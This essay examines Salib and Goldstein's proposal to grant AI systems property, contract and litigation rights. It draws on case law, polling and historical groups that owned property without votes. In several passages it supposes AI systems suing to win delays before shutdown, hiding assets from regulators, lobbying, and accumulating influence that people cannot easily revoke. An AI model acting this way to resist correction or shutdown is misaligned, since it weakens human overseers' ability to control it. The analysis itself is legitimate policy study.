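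AI systems could make it cheaper to use lawsuits for political influence. Filing a civil case in a US federal court costs $405, and software could draft the complaint for very little. A small town considering a ban on new data centres would still have to pay a lawyer to respond, although AI tools could reduce that bill too. A newspaper that criticised an AI system's business might face the same problem.

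Courts have some protection against a flood of such cases. A company must normally use a licensed lawyer in federal court, and a judge can punish a lawyer who files a baseless claim. If AI systems also had to use a lawyer, each case would need a human lawyer willing to sign it. Many states also let people sued over their public statements ask for early dismissal and recover their costs.

Settlements can change policy without a ruling. In 2024 the National Association of Realtors, the main American trade group for estate agents, settled lawsuits by home sellers over agents' commissions. It agreed to pay $418 million and to bar agents from advertising commissions for buyers' agents on the databases where they list homes. This changed how people sell homes across much of the country, although no legislature had voted for it and most buyers and sellers had no part in the negotiations.

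An AI system could do something similar with contract rights alone. Suppose it sued the three largest cloud computing companies for shutting it down without notice, and they settled by promising every AI customer 90 days' warning. Smaller providers might copy the term to stay competitive. Regulators who wanted AI systems shut down quickly in an emergency would then find that most of the industry had promised to give 90 days' warning first. A statute could override those promises, but somebody would have to notice the problem and get the statute passed.

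### Litigation as political expression

In *NAACP v. Button* (1963), the Supreme Court called litigation by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, "a form of political expression". The NAACP's lawyers encouraged black parents in Virginia to sue for desegregated schools and represented them without charge. In 1956 Virginia had widened its ban on soliciting clients to cover organisations like the NAACP. The Court held that the ban violated the First Amendment, and observed that a minority which cannot win elections may have no other practical way to seek change.

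AI systems without votes would be in a similar position, though they wouldn't necessarily have the NAACP's rights. More immediately, a human-run organisation that recruited AI systems as clients and brought test cases for them could rely on *Button*, so a legislature would struggle to ban its work. The protection is weaker for lawyers who mainly want fees. In 1978 the Court protected a civil liberties lawyer who had offered free help by letter, but allowed Ohio to discipline another lawyer who had sought paying clients among accident victims.

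*Button* also complicates Salib and Goldstein's suggestion that AI systems should lose their rights if they invest in political influence. An AI system that sues over an unpaid bill is clearly just using a contract right. If it chose that suit from 60 possible cases because it might change the law, the suit looks more like political spending, even though the complaint could be identical. A regulator would have to judge the system's motive for suing.

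### From private claims to constitutional claims

Salib and Goldstein accept that contract, property and tort rights alone would not be enough. An AI system that could enforce contracts would also need due process, at least in ordinary private suits, meaning a fair hearing before anyone took its property. They want its property to be safe from seizure by governments as well as private parties, which would give it a reason to sue the state.

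A legislature could provide both protections by statute and later withdraw them. The Constitution might offer protection that a legislature could not withdraw. The Fifth Amendment bars the government from depriving any "person" of property without due process, so an AI system would have to persuade a court that it was a person. The next clause, which does not mention persons, bars the government from taking "private property" for public use without just compensation. An AI system could argue that this clause protects anything the law lets it own.

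Cases involving foreign owners partly support that argument. In 1931 the Supreme Court allowed a Russian company, which had no say in American politics, to claim compensation for shipbuilding contracts that the US government had taken over during the First World War. Salib and Goldstein also note that foreign companies operating abroad have no free-speech rights under the US Constitution. A court could therefore protect an AI system's property without protecting its political speech, although American companies that started with property protection used litigation to gain protection for political speech too.

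### A tax on computing power

Suppose Congress taxed computer chips owned by AI systems at 30% of their value each year, while human owners paid 1%. An AI system with $100 million of chips would owe $30 million a year instead of $1 million. If a test case cost $3 million and winning might save $29 million a year for ten years, the case would be worth bringing with only a little more than a 1% chance of success (ignoring discounting), so the system could consider several suits.

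| Suit | Prospects | Could a statute close it off? |
|---|---|---|
| A refund, because officials valued the chips wrongly | Good, if AI systems may file refund claims | Largely. Congress decides who may claim and can make them pay the tax first |
| Breach of contract, because the government had promised a lower rate | Reasonable, if the promise was explicit | For future contracts, yes. Cancelling existing promises could itself be unconstitutional |
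| Equal protection, because human owners pay less | Poor, even if an AI system is a person | No, if the courts recognise the right |
| Taking without compensation | Poor against a tax, much better if officials seized the chips | No, if the clause covers property that an AI system owns |

The contract claim is closest to what Salib and Goldstein propose. In 1996 the Supreme Court held the federal government liable for breaking promises to savings banks about how they could count their capital, after Congress changed the rules. Congress could still change the policy, but the government had to pay for doing so. An AI system that supplied essential services to the government might be able to bargain for a similar promise about taxes.

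The Southern Pacific pursued the equal protection claim, and later history suggests that an AI system would lose it. In 1973 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld an Illinois tax on personal property that companies had to pay and individuals did not. Companies were legal persons by then, but legislatures have wide freedom to tax different kinds of owners differently. The Court has also said repeatedly that ordinary taxes are not takings.

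Congress could try to block the constitutional claims by barring AI systems from suing the government. That would probably work if courts decided that AI systems have no constitutional rights. If courts decided that they do, it might not, because the Supreme Court avoids reading statutes in ways that leave no court to hear a constitutional claim. Congress would find it harder to exclude an AI-run company, because companies already have these rights and human shareholders would pay part of the tax.

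### Courts that refused non-human litigants

So far, American courts have given little encouragement to non-humans that have no company to sue through. In *Naruto v. Slater* (2018), an animal rights group sued in the name of a macaque that had taken photographs of itself with David Slater's camera. A federal appeals court reluctantly held that its own precedent allowed an animal to have standing, but the macaque lost because the Copyright Act does not expressly let animals sue. The suit had still led Slater to agree, before the ruling, to give a quarter of his future income from the pictures to charities that protect macaques' habitat.

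New York's highest court ruled five to two in 2022 that Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, could not use habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful detention. The majority said that the procedure protects human liberty and that any change was up to the legislature. One of its reasons was that animals cannot bear legal duties, which would apply less easily to an AI system that could be held to its contracts and made to pay for harm it caused.

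In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a human litigant, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler, sought to register a copyright with his AI system as the author. A federal appeals court held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, partly because copyright belongs first to the author and a machine cannot own property. If a legislature gave AI systems property rights, this part of the reasoning would no longer hold, but the court also had other reasons, such as the Act's references to an author's lifespan and heirs.

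In all three cases, the court declined to give a non-human a right that the law did not clearly grant. Courts can rule differently when the law does grant such a right. Ecuador's constitution has granted rights to nature since 2008, and in 2021 the country's Constitutional Court relied on them to stop mining in the Los Cedros cloud forest. A local government brought that case, so humans chose the forest's lawyers and arguments, whereas an AI system might choose its own.

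These cases suggest that much would depend on what a legislature wrote. It could let AI systems sue private parties over unpaid debts, damaged property and similar wrongs, but for nothing else. In Chicago Booth's *Why Corporations Always Win at the Supreme Court*, Winkler proposes something like this for companies. He would treat them as persons with only the rights that suit persons of that kind, as the law already does with children. The Bank of the United States overcame the limits of its grant because Marshall looked to the rights of its human members. An AI system that owned itself would have no such members, so the same limits would probably hold better against it than against an AI-run company.

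Giving AI systems only a narrow capacity to sue creates a problem for Salib and Goldstein's plan, since a system that could not sue the government would have less reason to trust that it could keep what it earned. They recognise that future governments might tax AI systems so heavily that their rights meant little. They reply that few governments do this to foreigners who cannot vote, because it would destroy the gains from trading with them. If they are right, AI systems could rely on their property rights without being able to challenge tax laws in court, and a legislature could bar such suits without removing the systems' reason to cooperate.

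## How owning, trading and suing could make AI systems accepted

Few Americans would approve if a legislature gave AI systems economic rights today. In a June 2026 poll of registered voters, 77% said AI should always remain a tool that humans control, according to The Lion's *Poll*. Only 11% said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. Under premise 4 of the conversion argument, such attitudes would soften as people got used to AI systems that owned things, traded and sued.

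### What makes an actor legitimate

The sociologist Max Weber observed in *Economy and Society* (1922) that rulers never rely only on force and rewards. They also encourage people to believe that rulers are entitled to rule, and for Weber this belief makes them legitimate. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham objected that on this account a government could become legitimate by running a good publicity campaign. He proposed three tests instead: the powerful must have gained their power under the rules, beliefs shared by the powerful and everyone else must justify those rules, and people must show their consent through their actions.

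Premise 4 is a prediction about what people will believe, so it concerns legitimacy in Weber's sense. Beetham's test of consent suggests how trade could change those beliefs. He counts making an agreement with a more powerful party as consent, even if the person signs only for the money. This is partly because other people can see the agreement being made. If millions of people signed contracts with AI systems, someone who thought AI systems owning property was outrageous would have to explain why their neighbours kept signing.

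Another sociologist, Mark Suchman, distinguished three kinds of legitimacy in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), based on people's reasons for accepting an organisation.

| Kind | Why people accept the actor | How economic rights could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | It is useful to them | An AI system employs 400 people in a small town, and they would lose their jobs if it lost its property |
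| Moral | They think it is right | An AI system pays its debts, compensates people it harms and gives money to a children's hospital |
| Cognitive | They take it for granted | After 20 years of AI landlords, tenants find them no stranger than housing companies |

Suchman thought that pragmatic legitimacy is the easiest kind to get and the least durable. A supplier who likes an AI customer because it pays on time will change her mind when it stops paying. Cognitive legitimacy is the hardest to get, but it lasts because people rarely reconsider what they take for granted, such as a company's right to own a building.

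Gifts can help with moral legitimacy, within limits. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 1,600 public library buildings in the United States, and many people now know him better for those than for the violent 1892 strike at his company's steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania. But trade unions still remembered the strike in 1904, when they helped persuade voters in Wheeling, West Virginia, to turn down a Carnegie library. People might be just as suspicious of an AI system's gifts, and they could resent its wealth, as people have often resented wealthy minorities.

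### Whether trade changes attitudes

Some of the best evidence that trade makes groups more tolerant comes from India. In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), the economist Saumitra Jha compared medieval overseas trading ports with other towns. Muslims had advantages in Indian Ocean trade, so Hindus and Muslims in the ports had good reasons to do business with each other. Between 1850 and 1950, the old ports were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots, although their populations were more mixed and Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of the trade two centuries earlier. Jha attributes the difference to the survival of local institutions that traders had built to support their dealings.

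Jha ties this effect to particular conditions in the ports, where each group offered something that the other could not easily copy and the groups had ways of sharing the gains. AI systems might offer people plenty that people could not do themselves. But if AI systems could also do nearly everything that people do, they would need their human partners less than a Muslim shipowner needed Hindu merchants. Comparative advantage could keep the two sides trading, as Salib and Goldstein argue, without making either side hard to replace. Jha's main measure is also the absence of riots, and people can refrain from rioting against a group without accepting that it may press its interests in politics.

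In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Jha and Moses Shayo describe an experiment on financial trading. Before Israel's 2015 election, they recruited more than 1,300 likely voters, gave a randomly chosen group of them Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, and encouraged that group to trade for up to seven weeks. The traders became more likely to vote for parties that supported the peace process. They were also less opposed to concessions and more aware of what conflict could cost the economy.

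Owning Israeli assets changed participants' votes about as much as owning Palestinian ones, which suggests that they had learned to worry about the economy rather than to think better of Palestinians. If this carried over to AI, people whose pensions were invested in AI-run companies might oppose a law that threatened those companies without liking AI systems any more than before. An AI system that owned itself would get less of this protection because it would have no shareholders, although banks that had lent it money would want it to stay in business.

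Millions of people evidently find today's AI products useful but still disapprove of AI. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 poll in which 50% of Americans said AI is good for them personally and 57% said it is bad for society.

Familiarity doesn't have a consistent effect on moral concern either. For *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) surveyed two groups of American adults in late 2024, one nationally representative and the other from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The Prolific group showed less moral concern for AI, even though 64% of them had held a conversation with an AI system or robot, compared with 29% of the representative sample. However, individuals who read and watched more about AI tended to show more concern. Nobody in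 either group had dealt with an AI system that owned anything.

### The expressive effect of law

A statute granting AI systems economic rights might itself change attitudes. In *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015), the legal scholar Richard McAdams argues that laws affect behaviour partly by giving people information. Legislators have strong reasons to find out what voters think, so a new law is evidence of what most people approve of. A smoker who hears that the city has banned smoking in restaurants learns that her neighbours mind the smoke more than she realised, and may put out her cigarette even if nobody enforces the ban. Someone who believed that only eccentrics thought AI systems should own property would learn from a statute that a majority of legislators were willing to vote for it. By the same reasoning, state bans on AI personhood would encourage people to reject the idea.

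Research on same-sex marriage offers a test of this theory. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. After the ruling, people thought that more of their fellow citizens supported it, but their own opinions had not changed. Such a shift could still help AI systems politically. A senator deciding whether to meet an AI system's lobbyist cares how voters would react, and might take a statute giving AI systems economic rights as a sign that they would not mind.

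The body that grants a right may matter too. Eugene Ofosu and colleagues found in 2019 that bias against gay people fell faster in states after they legalised same-sex marriage themselves. In states where it became legal only because of the federal ruling, bias rose. If attitudes to AI worked the same way, AI systems would gain more acceptance from rights granted by a state's own legislature than from rights won in federal court, which might provoke a backlash. The comparison is loose, because many voters already had gay friends and relatives.

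### What surveys show about AI rights

Support for AI rights varies widely between surveys, mostly because they ask different questions. The June 2026 poll by Noble Predictive Insights for The Center Square, a news service, had 2,585 respondents. Support for eventual rights or personhood was 11% among both Democrats and Republicans, 21% among people aged 18 to 29, and 24% among Black respondents. Twelve percent of voters were unsure.

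The poll made people choose between human control and legal rights, even though companies have legal rights and humans control them. Someone willing to buy from an AI-run company with human shareholders might still say that AI should always be a tool. The question also grouped all rights together, so the result is better evidence that voters reject personhood for AI than that they would object to an AI system enforcing a contract.

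The Sentience Institute, a research group that supports legal rights for sentient beings, found in its 2023 surveys that 38% of Americans supported legal rights for AI systems that can feel. That is more than three times the share in the 2026 poll, though the Institute leaves out people with no opinion, which raises its percentages somewhat. Pauketat and colleagues report that 66% of the representative sample in the Institute's 2024 survey supported a ban on developing sentient AI, up from 58% in 2021. Salib and Goldstein's proposal would apply whether or not an AI system could feel, so people who support rights for sentient AI may not support it.

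In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about particular kinds of rights for AI. Respondents were told to imagine an AI system that they were confident had experiences of its own. Both groups gave the least support to autonomy, to civil and political rights such as voting and free expression, and to computing rights such as access to energy, though 49% of the public agreed with the computing rights. Large majorities wanted the system to be accountable for its actions. Support for protecting its welfare was far lower than for protecting animals or the environment, and about the same as for protecting businesses.

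The demand for accountability gives supporters of economic rights a promising argument, because an AI system with its own property can pay for the harm it causes. *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) suggests that supporters would need to explain this argument to the public. The study asked 1,270 American internet users about 11 possible rights for future AI systems and robots. Respondents most strongly rejected the rights to hold assets and to life, and favoured only protection from cruel treatment.

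The participants then spent about a minute and a half reading a set of cards and answered again. The cards with the largest effect gave examples of non-humans that already have rights, including companies and a river in New Zealand. They raised support for AI systems making contracts, suing and holding assets by 0.5 to 0.6 points each, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Across all the sets of cards, about 17% of the people whose average answer had been opposed switched to being in favour, although no right's average score moved from disapproval to approval. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) takes this as a sign that educational campaigns could change public opinion.

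That conclusion is too strong. Every participant read material that leaned towards AI rights, so the researchers had no neutral group for comparison, and some people may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The researchers also didn't check whether the change lasted. But the comparison with companies was the most effective at winning support for the rights that Salib and Goldstein propose, and advocates of those rights would certainly use it.

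### Support for AI systems that own nothing

Some people already campaign for AI systems, even though these systems have no property or rights. OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users complained. In February 2026 the company retired GPT-4o again, while facing eight lawsuits alleging that the model's overly validating answers had contributed to suicides and mental health crises (Cheong 2026, *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*). Users ran a "Save 4o" campaign, and some argued that replacing the model was cruel and violated its rights. OpenAI did not reverse its decision this time, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

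Their attachment was often romantic. Cheong describes people who wear engagement rings for their AI companions and tell their children about the relationship. One user wrote that she had cried without stopping when her "AI husband" of ten months rejected her after a change to the model. Cheong opposes marriage between humans and AI systems, but expects pressure for legal recognition to build well before anyone can tell whether the systems feel anything. People who experience a companion as responsive will, in Cheong's view, feel that the law is denying something real.

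The United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR) campaigns for AI systems in general. Michael Samadi, a Texas businessman, founded it with a chatbot called Maya, and in 2025 he said its leaders included three humans and seven AI systems. Brakel (2026) writes in *Should AIs be people too?* that UFAIR wants AI systems to have political rights as well as the narrow personhood of a company, and that it has compared bans on AI personhood to the laws that once denied women the vote. Brakel works for the Future of Life Institute, which opposes AI personhood.

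These campaigns show that AI systems can gain devoted supporters without the rights to own, trade or sue, but those rights could make the support more effective. GPT-4o could not rent a server or hire a lawyer, and its supporters could only petition the company that owned it. If its supporters had been able to give it money, and the law had let it own a copy of itself, it might still be running. A wealthy AI system could also fund an organisation like UFAIR, which is currently tiny.

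Mises Wire's *The Public Choice Problem of AI Rights* predicts that organised interests will exploit this sort of attachment. Developers of AI companions and groups that campaign for them stand to gain a lot from favourable laws, while everyone else would each lose only a little. Voters lose nothing by being wrong about whether AI systems can feel, so the article predicts that they will adopt their political side's view. The identical 11% among Democrats and Republicans suggests that this hasn't happened yet.

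### Accepted in business, unwelcome in politics

Even if people came to accept AI systems as traders, they might still object to them as lobbyists and donors, as many Americans do with companies. By 2010, American companies had owned property and made contracts for more than two centuries, and the public widely accepted these rights. But in an ABC News and *Washington Post* poll a few weeks after that year's *Citizens United* ruling, 80% of Americans opposed letting companies and unions spend as much as they liked to help candidates win.

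This counts against premise 4 if the premise means that trade makes an actor welcome in politics. It is less reassuring about influence, because companies kept spending after the ruling even though the public disapproved. They needed courts to protect the spending and people to keep accepting that companies should exist and own things. An AI system might likewise buy political influence that most voters thought it should not have, as long as nobody seriously tried to take away its property.

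### Whether people could take the rights back

Salib and Goldstein accept that economic rights might be hard to withdraw, but they expect people to unite and override those rights if AI systems did something frightening enough. They add that doing so would have "lower moral stakes" than denying a human suspect due process, because the rights were meant to keep humans safe.

Frightening events sometimes override settled property rights. In 2010 the German government allowed the country's nuclear reactors to run for longer. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, it shut the oldest ones within days, and that summer parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. The reactors' owners had money, lawyers and thousands of employees, but they could not prevent the closures. They did win partial compensation in Germany's Constitutional Court, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4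 billion. A legislature that withdrew AI systems' rights might face similar claims, at least from people who had invested in the systems or were owed money by them.

Companies are a less encouraging example. When the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud, Congress passed stricter rules on company accounts. It did not consider abolishing companies, because people took companies for granted and blamed the ones involved. After decades of ordinary dealings with AI systems, people might likewise respond to an AI disaster by punishing only the system responsible. Salib and Goldstein could answer that AI systems are less varied than companies. If one copy of a model tried to seize power, people would have good reason to fear every other copy.

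In the moral part of their reply, Salib and Goldstein also assume that people would remember why the rights existed. A legislature might grant property rights to AI systems purely for human safety, but someone who grew up with AI employers and AI neighbours could come to think that an AI system deserves to keep what it has earned. She would then see seizing its property as theft, whatever the legislature had intended. Moral legitimacy would therefore raise the stakes, which Salib and Goldstein count on being low.

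Their reply works much less well for harm that is gradual and lawful. Suppose AI systems bought 2% of a city's rental housing every year and lobbied the state to let landlords raise rents faster. They kept to their leases and repaired boilers promptly. After 15 years they would own 30% of the rental housing, and tenants would be paying more, but no single event would have alarmed anyone. Economists would disagree about how much of the increase the AI systems had caused. The builders the AI systems employed, the banks that had lent to them and the tenants with good leases would have reasons to oppose taking the systems' property away.

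When a law creates a group of people who benefit from it and will defend it, political scientists call this policy feedback. In 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both houses of Congress, and had promised for seven years to repeal the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law. Millions of people had insurance through it by then, and repeal failed in the Senate by one vote. AI systems with economic rights could also spend their own money resisting the repeal of those rights.

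Recent polls suggest that general fear of AI would not make up for the lack of a crisis. About eight in ten Americans think it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). There is less agreement that AI is developing too fast, which about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans believe. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named it as one of their two most important issues. An attack by AI systems would surely raise that 6%, but slowly rising rents in a few cities probably would not.

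People can withdraw rights without a crisis if the rights expire unless a legislature renews them. The charter of the Bank of the United States expired this way in 1811, when Congress did not renew it.

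## Groups that held property without political rights

A right that expires unless a legislature renews it is easy to take back, but its holder cannot plan far ahead. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to expect a long future of trade, so it matters to them whether property is safe when its owner has no vote.

Salib and Goldstein consider two views of what political rights do. On one view, which they trace to economists such as George Stigler and Gary Becker, politics mostly moves money between groups. If AI systems could vote, they might win cheap electricity for their data centres at human taxpayers' expense, and every dollar they gained, someone else would lose. Salib and Goldstein doubt that such rights would promote peace, for the same reason they doubt that protections against deletion would.

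On the other view, politics also sets the rules of property, so AI systems might need a say in government to protect themselves against ruinous taxes. Salib and Goldstein answer that the property of foreign companies and noncitizen immigrants is usually safe even though they can't vote. They leave open whether AI systems should have political rights.

That answer relies on groups whose property is fairly safe today. Many other groups have owned property without political rights, and some fared much worse.

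| Group | Informal influence | Formal political rights | Safety of property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident foreigners in Athens, 5th and 4th centuries BC | Some, through public gifts and friendships with leading citizens | For a few individuals | Usually good, but the government seized rich men's property in 404–403 BC |
| Portuguese merchants of Jewish descent, 1536–1773 | Considerable at times, much of it paid for | Legal equality in 1773 | Poor |
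| The English East India Company, 1600–1858 | Great | None for the Company, though its shareholders could sit in Parliament | Good for shareholders' money, poor for the Company's trading privileges |
| American married women, 1839–1920 | Some | The vote by 1920, though Southern states kept many black women from using it | Good, with some losses |
| Foreign investors since 1960 | Considerable | None | Good in most countries now, but poor in many during the 1960s and 1970s |

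### Resident foreigners in Athens

Metics were free foreigners who settled in Athens. They could not vote, own land, or serve as jurors or magistrates, and they paid a poll tax (Watson 2010, *The Origin of Metic Status at Athens*). But they could trade and run workshops, and some grew rich. The speechwriter Lysias and his family had a shield workshop with 120 slaves, according to the Foundation of the Hellenic World.

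Pericles, the city's leading politician, had persuaded Lysias's father to move to Athens, and the family paid for choruses at festivals and ransomed Athenian prisoners of war. Their connections and public spending did not protect them after Sparta defeated Athens in 404 BC and put a group of oligarchs, the Thirty, in power. The Thirty picked out rich metics (10, 30 or 60, depending on the ancient source) to kill and rob. They executed Lysias's brother, and Lysias escaped by bribing one of them. He later claimed that they had wanted money and used disloyalty as a pretext. Bakewell (1999), in *Lysias 12 and Lysias 31*, thinks money, politics and a wish to test the oligarchs' nerve probably all played a part.

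The Thirty also killed about 1,500 citizens, so political rights did not protect people while the Thirty ruled. Citizenship helped more after democrats overthrew them in 403 BC. Exiles got back their land and houses, but they recovered only those seized goods that were still unsold, and buyers could keep the rest, according to a speech that Rubinstein (2013) translates. Citizens lost goods under this rule too, but metics did worse because they had never been allowed to own land or houses, so all their property was of the kind that buyers could keep.

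Lysias had helped supply the democrats with shields and mercenaries. Their leader, Thrasybulus, persuaded the assembly to make his foreign supporters citizens, but another politician blocked the decree in court. An inscription records a later reward for some of the foreigners who fought. Livius' *Citizenship for the liberators of Athens* suggests that the reward was full citizenship, but Bakewell thinks too much of the text is missing to tell. Lysias responded to confiscation by helping to pay for a change of government, and people who fear wealthy AI systems would expect one to do the same.

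Metics also had reason to keep their wealth in forms they could easily carry and hide, and Bakewell thinks this encouraged rumours about how rich they were. By contrast, the Foundation of the Hellenic World says that metics allowed by the city to own land or pay taxes like citizens were especially keen to keep their property visible. Salib and Goldstein want AI systems to disclose information to regulators and would deny them broad privacy rights, partly because conflict is more likely when each side has to guess how strong the other is. But an AI system that expected the government to seize any assets it found would have a strong reason to hide them.

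### Merchants in Portugal

King Manuel I forced Portugal's Jews to convert to Christianity in 1497. Many of their descendants, known as New Christians, became merchants. From 1536 the Portuguese Inquisition tried people it suspected of practising Judaism in secret, and those it convicted could lose their property. Rules about ancestry also kept New Christians out of many public offices. Hardly anyone in Portugal could vote, so other merchants were safer mainly because the Inquisition had less reason to suspect them.

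New Christians repeatedly paid for protection. In 1605 they obtained a general pardon after promising the crown 1.7 million cruzados, an enormous sum. In 1649 King João IV was at war with Spain and fighting the Dutch in Brazil, and he needed their capital for a new company to trade with Brazil. He exempted those who invested in it from confiscation. *Merchant groups in the 17th-century Brazilian sugar trade* describes how António Vieira, a Jesuit who served the king as a diplomat, had preached on behalf of New Christians. According to a catalogue by the auction house Kestenbaum, Vieira insisted that the exemption cover even people the Inquisition had already convicted.

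The exemption lasted eight years. João died in 1656, and his widow, ruling as regent, withdrew it the next year. The merchants later found a stronger protector in Pope Clement X, who suspended the Portuguese Inquisition in 1674 after they sent representatives to Rome. His successor let it resume in 1681. *New Christians, Converted Hindus, Jesuits, and the Inquisition* (Franco and Tavares, 2021) describes Jesuits who criticised the Inquisition's practices even though their order collaborated with it. New Christians gained legal equality only in 1773, when it was granted by the Marquis of Pombal, a chief minister who wanted to strengthen Portuguese commerce.

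For more than two centuries, the benefits of trade did not keep these merchants' property safe, although the king's advisers could see that persecution drove capital abroad. The historian Carla Vieira finds that many New Christian merchants were still leaving for England in the early eighteenth century and kept trading with Portugal from there. Trade probably failed to protect them mainly because the gains and losses from persecution fell on different people. Confiscated wealth helped pay for the Inquisition, while merchants, their creditors and the crown bore most of the cost of lost trade. Salib and Goldstein treat a government as a single actor that weighs the whole cost of heavy taxes. But a finance ministry short of money, or a party facing an election, might gain from taxing AI systems heavily even if the country lost.

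### The East India Company

A ruler strong enough to protect property is also strong enough to take it. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, examines this problem in seventeenth-century England. The Stuart kings forced rich subjects to lend to them and dismissed judges who ruled against them. Lenders knew that a king who promised to stop would want to break the promise the next time he needed money. After the revolution of 1688, the king could no longer raise taxes without the consent of Parliament, where property owners were well represented, and from 1701 he could not dismiss judges at will. Lenders became much more willing to trust the government. Its debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate it paid fell from 14% in the early 1690s to about 3% in the 1730s.

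If North and Weingast are right, AI systems that own property have a reason to want seats in Parliament, or at least allies there. But the revolution of 1688 may have mattered less for ordinary property than for loans to the government. The economic historian Gregory Clark compared returns on English land and other private assets over several centuries, and in 1996 reported no visible improvement after 1688. Lenders also did not need a vote to benefit. Dutch investors bought a good deal of English government debt in the eighteenth century, and they were fairly safe because English voters held the same debt and would have been alarmed if Parliament had stopped paying.

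The East India Company held a monopoly on English trade with Asia under a charter that the crown could change. In 1635 Charles I licensed a rival, and in 1640 he took a large stock of the Company's pepper on credit and never fully paid for it. Bogart (2015), in *'There can be no Partnership with the King'*, argues that unstable institutions held the Company back until as late as the mid-eighteenth century, well after the date that North and Weingast emphasise.

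The Company tried to buy political security. In 1693 alone it spent more than £80,000 on secret payments, many of them to win support for a new charter. Parliament investigated the payments, and in 1698 it chartered a competing company that had offered the government a £2 million loan. The two companies merged in 1709.

Later the Company conquered much of India, and some of its employees came home rich enough to buy seats in Parliament. About 45 of these men, nicknamed nabobs, were members between 1784 and 1790, according to *The East India Company and Religion, 1698-1858*. People resented them and feared for the constitution. But the nabobs never acted as a group, which limited their effect on laws about India. Copies of an AI system with the same goals could probably act together much more easily.

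Parliament took control of the Company despite its wealth. UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* explains that new laws after a financial crisis in 1772 let the government intervene in the Company's affairs. The Company lost its Indian monopoly in 1813, its remaining trade in 1833 and its territory in 1858. But Parliament compensated the shareholders well. In 1833 it guaranteed them 10.5% a year, paid out of Indian taxes, and in 1874 it bought them out at £200 for every £100 of stock. Most shareholders were British, and many could vote or sit in Parliament, while the Indian taxpayers who paid them could do neither. Human shareholders in an AI-run company might be compensated similarly if a government closed it down, but an AI system that owned itself would have nobody in the legislature to insist on compensation.

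### Married women and the vote

In *Citizenship and Social Class* (1950), the sociologist T. H. Marshall divided the history of English citizenship into three stages. Civil rights, which include property, contract and access to the courts, developed mainly in the eighteenth century. Political rights followed in the nineteenth, and social rights, such as schooling and welfare, in the twentieth. If this were a general rule, we could expect AI systems with economic rights to gain the vote eventually.

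But T. H. Marshall also explained how civil rights led to political ones. After 1832, a man in an English town could vote if he occupied a house worth £10 a year, so he could qualify by working and saving. Modern democracies have dropped such property qualifications, so an AI system could not get the vote simply by growing rich. Marshall also said his account was about men, and that the position of married women was "peculiar".

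The history of married women's rights shows that neither property rights nor the vote leads automatically to the other. Under the common law, a wife's money and earnings generally belonged to her husband. Mississippi passed a limited law in 1839 that let married women own property. New York, which Brakel calls the first American state to do this, followed in 1848. It gave married women control of their wages in 1860 and women the vote in 1917. In the Netherlands, women gained the vote first, in 1919, and married women gained control of their own property only in 1956.

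Matthias Doepke and Michèle Tertilt, in *Women's Liberation: What's in It for Men?* (2009), offer a possible explanation for why American legislatures elected only by men gave wives property rights. In their model, men face a conflict of interest. A man would like his own wife to have no rights, but he wants other women, above all his daughters, to have them. Women with rights push their families to spend more on educating children. As education became more valuable, men gained more from having educated grandchildren, and from their children marrying educated people, than they lost in power over their wives. If this is right, it is a good precedent for Salib and Goldstein's idea that people in power grant economic rights when they benefit from doing so. But the men in the model also care about their daughters, and few voters would have a comparable attachment to an AI system.

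Before women could vote, their property was mostly safe, but it was less secure than men's. In 1862 New York's legislature repealed part of its 1860 law, including a widow's right to control property left for the care of her young children. In 1873 the town of Glastonbury, Connecticut, raised the tax assessments of two unmarried sisters, Abby and Julia Smith, and of two widows, but of no men. The sisters refused to pay because they had no vote in town affairs, and the tax collector seized seven of their cows. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* makes a similar complaint about its imaginary AI system, Emma, who must live under rules that she has no say in. The complaint would be harder to dismiss if Emma also paid taxes, so governments that taxed AI wealth would give AI systems an argument for representation.

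Some women used their wealth to campaign for the vote. The publisher Miriam Leslie, who died in 1914, left most of her fortune to the suffrage leader Carrie Chapman Catt. Relatives contested the will, but Catt eventually received nearly $1 million and spent much of it on the campaign. Leslie's private property helped women gain formal political rights, although men still had to vote for the change.

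The vote then gave women influence that their property had not. In a 2008 study, the economist Grant Miller compared American states that gave women the vote at different times. Politicians responded quickly with more spending on public health, an issue women had campaigned on for decades, and child deaths fell by 8% to 15%.

A suffrage campaign for AI systems would face an objection that women's campaigns did not. Brakel points out that "one person, one vote" assumes nobody can mass-produce persons. Giving women the vote predictably roughly doubled the electorate, but if each copy of an AI system could vote, whoever made the most copies would win. This is a good reason to think that AI systems would stay at T. H. Marshall's first stage for a long time, however rich they became.

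### Foreign investors

Foreign investors are the closest case to the one Salib and Goldstein have in mind. A German car company with a factory in South Carolina has no vote there, and federal law bars foreign nationals from spending on American elections. But its managers can easily meet the governor, because the state wants the jobs.

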